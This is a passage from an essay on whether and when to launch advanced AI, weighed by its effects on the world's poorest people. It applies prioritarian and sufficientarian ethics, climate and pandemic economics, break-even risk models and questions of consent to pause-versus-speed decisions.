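The earlier gamble replaces 25 units of future well-being with an even chance of 49 or 4. As before, ex post prioritarians refuse it on behalf of a young woman who has had almost nothing so far. But they narrowly accept it for an older man with the same prospects who has already had 75 units. Without the gamble, his lifetime total will be 100, which has a square root of 10. With it, his total will be 124 or 79, and the average square root is about 10.01. In this example, ex post prioritarians switch from refusing to accepting when someone has had about 60 units.

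Ex ante prioritarians accept in both cases but count the young woman's expected gain about twice as much as the man's. Whole-life priority therefore gives more weight to poor young people, and ex post prioritarians have a particular reason to protect them from large losses. The exception is a child who will soon die without a new cure, because giving her priority favours speed.

Bostrom adds two complications. If doctors were going to find a way to greatly extend life even without advanced AI, people who would die before the discovery would be much worse off over their whole lives than people who would live to see it. Giving them priority would favour an earlier launch. But old people often care about their grandchildren, who have time to wait. Giving extra weight to everything old people care about therefore gives some to their grandchildren's interests, which slightly favours a later launch.

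### A precedent from climate policy

Climate economists have studied how the best policy changes when the poor bear more of the damage. In *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015) started with a standard model that divides the world into 12 regions. They then split each region into five income groups and varied how the region's climate damage fell on those groups.

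The table illustrates the possibilities with one person who earns $4,000 a year and another who earns $40,000. Together they lose $2,200, or 5 percent of their combined income. The last column values these losses using the model's assumption about the value of extra consumption, an elasticity of 2.

| How damage falls | Poorer person loses | Richer person loses | Total harm to well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
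| In proportion to income | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) | 1 |
| Equally in dollars | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) | 6.6 times as much |
| In inverse proportion to income | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) | 17 times as much |

Dennig and colleagues kept the assumptions of William Nordhaus, a critic of the economist Nicholas Stern, and changed only who suffered the climate damage. When damage is proportional to income, the best carbon price is close to the one in a model that ignores inequality within regions. It is considerably higher if everyone in a region loses the same amount, and higher still if the poor lose most. In the last case, the price is close to the high one that follows from Stern's assumptions, which give much more weight to future generations.

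Marc Fleurbaey and his fellow researchers also found that average growth can hide what happens to the poorest. If climate damage is inversely proportional to income, the poorest fifth of people in Africa do not get richer, even under the policy that looks best in the model without inequality. In Princeton SPIA's *More Aggressive Climate Policies Are Needed to Save the Future Poor* (2015), Fleurbaey warned against assuming that future generations will be "uniformly rich". The same warning applies to forecasts that advanced AI will make everyone wealthy.

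In the model, when everyone in a region loses the same amount, governments could compensate the poor instead of adopting the extra climate policy by taxing consumption at 65 percent and sharing the proceeds equally, provided that the tax did not discourage work. Few governments would do this. Sending money from rich regions to poor ones, in equal amounts per person, would not be enough at any tax rate.

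This model is utilitarian because the researchers add no priority for the worse-off. Adding it would make the distribution of damage matter even more. There is also little evidence on who suffers climate damage, though Dennig and colleagues think the poor probably lose a larger share of their income than the rich.

As with climate change, two AI catastrophes with the same total losses can justify very different amounts of caution, depending on who suffers the losses. The comparison fails when it comes to the burden of prevention. Dennig and colleagues assume that people pay for climate policy in proportion to their income, and they note that the best policy would be weaker if the poor paid a larger share. With AI, a poor patient could die waiting for a safer system if an earlier launch would have brought a cure that reached her. The climate model also treats damage as a predictable result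 of emissions, so it cannot help us choose between ex ante and ex post prioritarianism.

### A precedent from the COVID-19 pandemic

Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom (2021), in *Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compare both kinds of prioritarianism. They imagine that the United States must choose between letting the virus spread and imposing strict controls for a year, until a vaccine arrives. Without controls, 70 percent of people catch the virus. It kills 0.2 percent of those under 65 and about 3 percent of those over 65, with higher death rates among the poor. The controls prevent all of these deaths but reduce GDP for the year, and the question is how large a reduction would be worth accepting.

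In the table, only people under 65 pay the economic cost. Each range for prioritarians covers two strengths of priority, and the stronger one gives the lower figure.

| Who loses the larger share of income | Cost-benefit analysis | Utilitarian | Ex ante prioritarian | Ex post prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poor | 36.8% | 15.3% | 10.6–12.7% | 11.1–13.1% |
| Everyone loses the same share | 36.8% | 26.4% | 20.3–23.2% | 21.3–24% |
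| The rich | 36.8% | 40.9% | 38.2–39.7% | 40–41% |

Cost-benefit analysis gives the same answer in every row because it treats a dollar as equally important whoever loses it. It also adds up what people would pay to avoid the risk, which favours the rich. An old person in the poorest fifth is about three times as likely to die as one in the richest fifth, but would pay only about $6,200 to remove the risk, while the richer person would pay $119,000.

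Prioritarians usually accept a smaller loss of GDP than utilitarians do, so giving priority to the worse-off mostly favours less caution here. Old people, who have already had long lives, face most of the danger. Younger people bear the economic cost, and the poorest of them are among the worst-off over a whole life. Suppose the controls would cost 20 percent of GDP. If everyone lost the same share of income, utilitarians and both kinds of prioritarian would support the controls. If the poor lost a larger share, all three would oppose them.

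In this model, the limit depends much more on who pays than on who dies. With strong priority to the worse-off, an ex ante prioritarian's limit rises from 10.6 to 38.2 percent when the rich bear the larger burden instead of the poor. It rises by less than one percentage point when deaths fall more heavily on the poor instead of being unrelated to income.

Ex post prioritarians accept somewhat larger losses than ex ante prioritarians because they give great weight to people who actually die early. But some people will die young of other causes, and strict controls would make them poorer without saving them. Stronger priority therefore also lowers the largest loss that ex post prioritarians would accept. Ferranna and colleagues write at one point that concern for those killed by the virus leads ex post prioritarians to accept larger losses than utilitarians. In their results, this happens in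 only one case, when the rich bear more of the cost and priority is fairly weak, and there ex post prioritarians accept a loss of 41 percent and utilitarians 40.9 percent.

The pandemic model is useful for thinking about AI because caution about AI can also do harm, some of which may fall on people who will die of something else. But the remedy that works in the model can't help patients who die while AI companies wait. Unemployment benefits can shift the cost of a lockdown from poor people to rich ones, but nobody can give a patient back the years she lost to the delay.

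The pandemic also differs from an AI catastrophe in how certain the deaths are. Ferranna and colleagues suggest that the ex post approach may suit COVID-19 better because some people will definitely die, even though nobody knows which ones. That argument does not apply to an AI catastrophe, which might kill nobody or almost everybody. Their model also uses estimated death rates for a virus that is already spreading, while the chance of an AI catastrophe is guesswork.

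### What if only a minimum standard matters?

Sufficientarians think what matters is whether everyone has enough. They set a threshold for a decent life and give priority to people below it. In the simplest version, they count how many people a policy lifts above the threshold and how many it pushes below. Adler, Bossert and colleagues compare ex post forms of sufficientarianism and prioritarianism and find important differences.

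The choice of threshold can reverse the decision. Suppose the person at 25 is again offered an even chance of 100 or 16, which both kinds of prioritarian accepted under the square root.

| Threshold | Her position now | Her position after the gamble | Ex post decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above | Certainly above | Indifferent |
| 20 | Above | Even chance of falling below | Refuse |
| 50 | Below | Even chance of rising above | Accept |

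With a threshold of 20, an ex post sufficientarian would refuse the gamble even if the good outcome were a million, because the person already has enough and could only fall below the threshold. An ex ante sufficientarian would see no danger, because the person's expected well-being of 58 is above 20.

Counting only how many people are below the threshold can also encourage reckless gambles with the lives of the very poor. Suppose someone is at 10, the threshold is 20, and a launch gives her a one-in-three chance of reaching 30 and a two-in-three chance of falling to 2. Counting favours the launch because she is already below the threshold and might rise above it. Sufficientarians who measure how far below the threshold she is would reject the launch, because it raises her expected shortfall from 10 to 12.

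The same method works for whole populations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch has an 80 percent chance of lifting 300 million people out of extreme poverty and a 20 percent chance of pushing 1.5 billion into it. The expected number lifted out is 240 million and the expected number pushed in is 300 million, so the count favours caution. If success would instead lift out 500 million, the expected number lifted out would be 400 million, and the count would favour launching.

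Sufficientarians have to count the dead as below the threshold. Otherwise extinction would look like a success because it would leave nobody below it, just as a plague that kills poor people can lower the poverty rate.

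## When would waiting serve the worst-off, and could protection do the job instead?

Bostrom's break-even risk of 97 percent comes from a model in which success reaches everybody and failure kills everybody. If the poor, meaning people with low incomes today, would get fewer of the cures and suffer more of the deaths, they should accept less risk than that. A small extension of his model gives an idea of how much less. Its inputs are invented, so the results illustrate how the factors combine and are not estimates.

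### A break-even risk for each group

Give each person's remaining life a value of 1 if nobody launches advanced AI. After a successful launch, a share s of the group has remaining lives worth G times as much, and the others notice no change. In a catastrophe, a share f of the group dies at once and the others carry on as before. If p is the probability of catastrophe, launching raises the group's average when

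(1 − p) × s(G − 1) > p × f

p < s(G − 1) ÷ [s(G − 1) + f]

| | Share who gain (s) | Share who die (f) | Break-even risk if G = 1.5 | Break-even risk if G = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor group | 20% | 50% | 17% | 93% |
| Rich group | 100% | 10% | 83% | 99.7% |

A G of 1.5 means living 60 more years instead of 40, and a G of 35 means living 1,400. With the smaller benefit, the two groups disagree about any risk between 17 and 83 percent. With the larger one, both should accept risks that most people would call insane. The size of the benefit therefore matters more than anything else in the model. The poor group should accept a 10 percent risk if G is above 1.28, and a 50 percent risk if G is above 3.5.

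Unequal access and unequal deaths contribute equally to the gap between the groups, because the rich group is five times as likely to gain and a fifth as likely to die. In an extinction, f is 1 for both groups, so they differ only in access. With G at 1.5, the poor group then breaks even at 9 percent and the rich group at 33 percent.

Interests also conflict within the poor group, which the average obscures. If people knew in advance who would get the treatments, the fifth who would get them would break even at 50 percent and the other four-fifths at zero. The 17 percent figure applies only to someone who doesn't know which group she is in. In practice people would often have a good idea, since a civil servant in the capital is more likely to get a new drug than a herder.

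Giving priority to the worse-off can change the decision when the groups' interests conflict. At a risk of 30 percent and a G of 1.5, launching raises the average value of a rich life by 0.32 and lowers that of a poor life by 0.08. If the groups are equally large and a remaining life counts the same in each, launching raises the total value. A prioritarian would oppose it only if they counted a change in a poor life more than four times as heavily as the same change in a rich one.

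The model leaves out future generations, the risk aversion in ex post prioritarianism, and the possibility that AI makes some lives worse without a catastrophe. It also assumes that survivors lose nothing, though the evidence on famine and lost income suggests that poor survivors would lose a great deal. If survivors in the poor group lost a fifth of the value of their remaining lives, the group's break-even risk would fall from 17 to 14 percent.

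### What would a year's delay cost?

People could also launch later, when the risk might be lower. Let p₀ be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and p₁ the probability a year from now. Let m be the share of people who will die during the year but whom AI would have saved. Someone who waits has to survive the year and then the launch, so waiting improves her chances if

(1 − m)(1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

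If m is 1 percent and the risk today is 10 percent, the risk has to fall to about 9.1 percent, so a cut to 9 percent is just enough.

Actual death rates are mostly lower than 1 percent. UN projections for 2026 imply that about 0.77 percent of the world's people will die this year. The rate is roughly 0.6 percent in Ethiopia, 0.8 percent in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 1.2 percent in Germany. Germany's rate is higher because its population is older, not because Germans are in worse health. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains that these rates are not adjusted for age.

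| | Yearly deaths that AI would prevent | A 10% risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, all deaths | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| DR Congo, all deaths | 0.8% | 9.3% |
| Ethiopia, all deaths | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| DR Congo, one death in five | 0.16% | 9.9% |
| Afghan newborns, all deaths in the first year | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Many people in poor countries die because they can't get treatments that already exist. For those countries, the row for one death in five is therefore probably closer to the truth than the rows that count every death, at least in the first years after a launch. Afghan newborns have by far the most to lose from a delay, but only if AI would reach their villages within the year.

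The table also covers only a catastrophe that kills everyone. If a catastrophe would kill half the people in the DR Congo, and AI would prevent every ordinary death there, the risk would have to fall from 10 percent to 8.5 percent to justify a one-year wait. If it would kill one German in ten, no reduction would be large enough, because launching at a 10 percent risk would give each German a 1 percent chance of dying in the catastrophe, which is less than the 1.2 percent who die in an ordinary year.

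### A correction to Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's timing formula gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year before the launch, because the average person has 40 years left. But people who can expect to live another 40 years rarely die in the next one, and the true annual death rate is less than a third of 2.5 percent. This matters because the best launch date in his formula depends on how many people are dying around that date, not on how many will die eventually.

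Using 1 percent instead allows for today's population getting older while it waits. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.6 years at 1 percent, compared with eight months at 2.5 percent.

The correction also lowers the risk at which an immediate launch is best. The table uses his 3 percent discount rate and the same pace of safety work. Its last column uses a 0.3 percent annual chance of dying, roughly that of a young adult in a poor country.

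| Life after success | 2.5% die each year | 1% die each year | 0.3% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer but no better | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| Twice as good | 25% | 17% | 13% |
| Ten times as good | 32% | 25% | 22% |

A healthy 25-year-old on $3 a day has almost no reason to hurry if AI would only lengthen her life. If it would also make her life ten times as good, she should still accept a 22 percent risk, because every year of waiting is another year of poverty. The correction weakens the argument from deaths much more than the argument from poverty, and it changes nothing for someone who is dying now.

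### Does waiting make AI safer?

Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

Gan, an economist, takes his starting numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's worked example covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control. Strict official limits on risk cut that chance to about 40 percent. Gan represents those limits as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that for the pause to have that effect, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger.

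Over a year, that compounds to a 64 percent fall in risk, compared with only 10 percent in the example from Bostrom's model. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The higher figure is not evidence that pauses work, because it is derived from a judgment that a pause would work.

The table shows how wrong the judgment would have to be before a year's delay stopped being worthwhile. It varies the initial risk and the productivity of research, and keeps the rest of Gan's set-up. It assumes that loss of control would kill everyone and that, without the delay, AI would prevent every death in the world that year.

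| Risk at full speed | After a year's pause, research as productive as in Gan's scenario | Half as productive | A tenth as productive | Waiting pays if the risk falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 74.8% |
| 20% | 8% | 13% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 4.3% |

Waiting fails the test in only one of the nine cases, where the risk starts low and research achieves very little. But that case is plausible. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent.

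What a company does during a pause also matters. In the scenario, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed if all the company's computers go to serving customers, and at more than twice its usual speed if the computers freed by the pause go to safety research. These multipliers are assumptions too, but it is hard to dispute that a pause harms patients as much when the safety team is idle as when it is working.

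Gan distinguishes the danger of using a model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Slowing down reduces the second danger only if people learn something in the meantime, and it increases the first.

People who build AI increasingly say that time would help. Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still calls for slower progress so that work on the risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes one or two extra years spent on safety could "greatly reduce the risk". He has seen more of the technology than almost anyone, but he offers no measurement to support this belief.

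In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He compares the usual picture of AI risk to rolling dice with fixed odds, and says that careful developers can make the odds of catastrophe very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and regards even Anthropic's best practice as badly inadequate. If that is right, a modest slowdown might do little to reduce the risk, and the choice is between a much longer wait and a very dangerous launch.

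The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* argues that the amount of time available for safety research still matters when AI systems do most or all of the work. This seems right, even if AI systems soon do that research very quickly, as long as some steps, such as watching how a system behaves in use, take a minimum amount of time however clever the researcher is.

### How a pause could go wrong

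Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm besides delaying the benefits. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Computers could keep improving in the meantime, making progress more explosive when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to support a later one that would do more good. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

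Two of his worries apply especially to the worst-off. A pause might cause a recession, which would reach poor countries through trade, remittances and aid. A pause would also prolong the period in which AI is good enough to help attackers but not good enough to defend everybody. A country that cannot patch its hospital computers would be exposed to attacks for longer.

He considers a pause by a single leading company the least dangerous kind, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But it would also be short, since the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would catch up in about a year. Gan calculates that if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as in his scenario, no policy can both keep the monthly danger below his chosen limit and finish within a year of the original schedule.

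Instead of fixing a launch date, developers could launch when tests suggest that the system is safe enough. In one of Bostrom's models, they run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 50 percent risk fails the test half the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. The break-even risk for the poor group in the first table is 17 percent, which lies between the two, so the tests can't reliably show whether launching would benefit that group.

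### Could protection replace delay?

Vulnerability isn't by itself a reason for delay. A person's danger is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by her chance of dying in one, so reducing either helps. If the probability is 10 percent and half of a group would die, each member has a 5 percent chance of dying. Cutting the probability to 9 percent reduces that to 4.5 percent. Cutting the share who would die from 50 to 45 percent has the same effect without making any patient wait.

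Protection reduces what the poor lose in a disaster, while sharing the benefits increases what they gain from success. In the model with G at 1.5, both methods raise the level of risk that the poor group should accept.

| Change | Share who gain | Share who die | Poor group's break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Better protection | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Wider access | 60% | 50% | 38% |
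| Both | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Protection and access therefore make speed easier to justify, which gives people who want speed a reason to pay for them. It also calls for suspicion, since promises of future protection are easy to make. The shares should reflect the clinics and payment systems that exist on the day of the launch, not those in a company's plans.

A cure helps a poor patient only once it reaches her clinic. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996. Six years later, by the World Health Organization's estimate, only about 50,000 of the more than four million people who needed it in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it. High prices and weak clinics caused far more deaths there than a few months' delay in the research would have.

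Suppose an AI-designed cure would reach poor patients eight years after the launch. If developers wait a year and donors shorten the gap to seven years, these patients get the cure just as soon, and safety researchers gain a year. An advocate of speed could rightly point out that the patients would do better still with a seven-year gap and no delay. But governments and drug companies could make up most of what the poor lose by waiting, and rushing gives up a year of safety research to help people who would still wait eight years for the cure.

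Savings, vaccines and grain stores can protect people in a disaster that some would survive, but they do nothing against extinction. If losing control of an AI system would kill everyone, the poor have the same options as the rich, which are to make the system safer or not to launch it.

### Who could deliver it in time?

The timings below are rough judgments, and assume that money is available.

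| Protection | Main danger | Who would have to act | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments by phone | Economic shock | Governments and donors | Weeks to months if the systems exist |
| Security updates | Cyberattack | Software and AI companies | Days to months |
| Tests in local conditions | Failure of AI systems in use | AI companies and local researchers | Months |
| Food reserves | Collapse of the food trade | Governments and aid agencies | Several years |
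| Disease surveillance, clinics and vaccine factories | Pandemic | Governments and donors | Five years or more |

Togo shows that a poor government can get cash to people quickly. In April 2020 it began sending money to informal workers through their phones, and within months it had paid more than half a million people. Permanent protection is much harder to provide. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that basic social protection for everyone in low-income countries would cost an extra $308 billion a year, more than half of those countries' combined GDP. They cannot pay that themselves, and donors are cutting aid. A cheaper package might still help. Hallegatte and colleagues estimated that measures such as early warnings, savings accounts and cash support would reduce the harm natural disasters do to well-being by about a fifth.

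A year's grain reserve for all 811 million people in extreme poverty would cost around $40 billion, not counting storage. Each person needs roughly 200 kilograms, which costs about $50 at $250 a tonne. The obstacle is the quantity, more than 160 million tonnes, which is not far below a year's world trade in wheat. Buying it all at once would raise the price of bread for the people it was meant to protect, so governments would have to build up the reserve over several years.

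The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed about $10 billion more a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. That is less than 1.5 percent of what the World Bank expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026. Money alone would not be enough, because training epidemiologists and nurses takes years. AI companies could make some of the tools available sooner by prioritizing work on broad antiviral drugs and malaria.

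Local tests are cheap, and AI companies could start them immediately. Ireri and colleagues describe two common mistakes: checking a model's answers without considering the system around it, and assuming that a safeguard that works in one society will work in another. A model might recommend the right dose in a laboratory test and still be dangerous in a clinic where the refrigerator fails every afternoon. Ireri and colleagues recommend open tools that other researchers can extend, testing in tiers to save money, and sharing the results. These tests would delay a release by weeks or months and directly protect the people who use the system, but they would not protect anyone from a virus made with a different model.

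The quickest measures protect people best against economic shocks and ordinary failures. Protection against pandemics and famine, which could kill far more people, takes the longest to build. If Amodei is right that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, clinics and food reserves will not be ready in time. Some delay might then be necessary for protection to work at all. But a year's delay won't strengthen a country's defences if donors cut their budgets during that year.

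Most of these measures would be worth having even if the AI danger turned out to be imaginary, because cash systems also help after floods and clinics also treat malaria. Delaying AI has no comparable side benefit for someone who is ill.

### Is it wrong to impose the risk without asking?

Even if a launch would give poor people a positive expected gain, it could still be wrong to expose them to the danger without their agreement. In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, the surgeon would need the patient's permission. If she refuses and he operates anyway, he wrongs her even if the odds were in her favour and the operation succeeds.

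We can't require everyone's permission for every risk. Drivers put strangers in slight danger, and requiring each stranger's consent would end driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a weaker condition, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can meet this condition because most people both impose the risk and benefit from other people's freedom to impose it.

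A launch of advanced AI would fall well short of the condition. A farmer in Malawi exposes nobody in California to a comparable danger and has no guarantee of a share in the benefits. An expected gain for the poor as a group would not be enough if four-fifths of them faced the danger and got nothing. Wider access and better protection would bring the launch closer to meeting the condition, so they matter for fairness as well as for people's odds.

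One reply is that delay is imposed on people too. Nobody has asked a woman dying of cancer in Kinshasa whether American companies should slow down. If a launch requires her permission, a pause seems to require it as well.

One defence of waiting is that killing someone is worse than failing to save her. A company that slows its own work may delay a cure for cancer, but it doesn't give anyone cancer. This defence is weaker when a government forbids the company to go ahead, because stopping a rescuer is worse than choosing not to be one. But even a rescuer may not run over a bystander on the way to the hospital, and others may stop him if he is about to. The objection to a government ban is therefore weaker when the launch would endanger some people to cure others than when the people in danger are the same people who would be saved.

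Society as a whole has a good reason to wait when in doubt, because a pause can end and a catastrophe cannot be undone. But the woman in Kinshasa will be dead when the pause ends, so its harm to her cannot be undone either.

Both choices impose something on people who have not agreed to it, so the lack of consent cannot settle the matter for either side, but it gives both a reason to find out what people want. There is little evidence of what the poor want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific agreement on its safety and "strong public buy-in". It also cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence before developers could show that it was safe and controllable, but Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity and among the richest people in the world.

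Governments of poorer countries could demand a say without being offered one. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that some of them have more influence than people assume. Countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could host the data centres that train powerful models, and some provide the workers who rate models' answers during training. They have also changed international rules before. In 2001, pressure from African countries, India and Brazil helped produce a World Trade Organization declaration that drug patents should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

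A government with that kind of influence might press for speed if it believes AI is essential to its country's development, or make access to its data centres depend on safety tests if it fears a catastrophe. Most of the countries with this leverage are not the poorest. Malawi, for example, has little that an AI company needs, and a landless labourer under a dictatorship would have no say even if her government had leverage.
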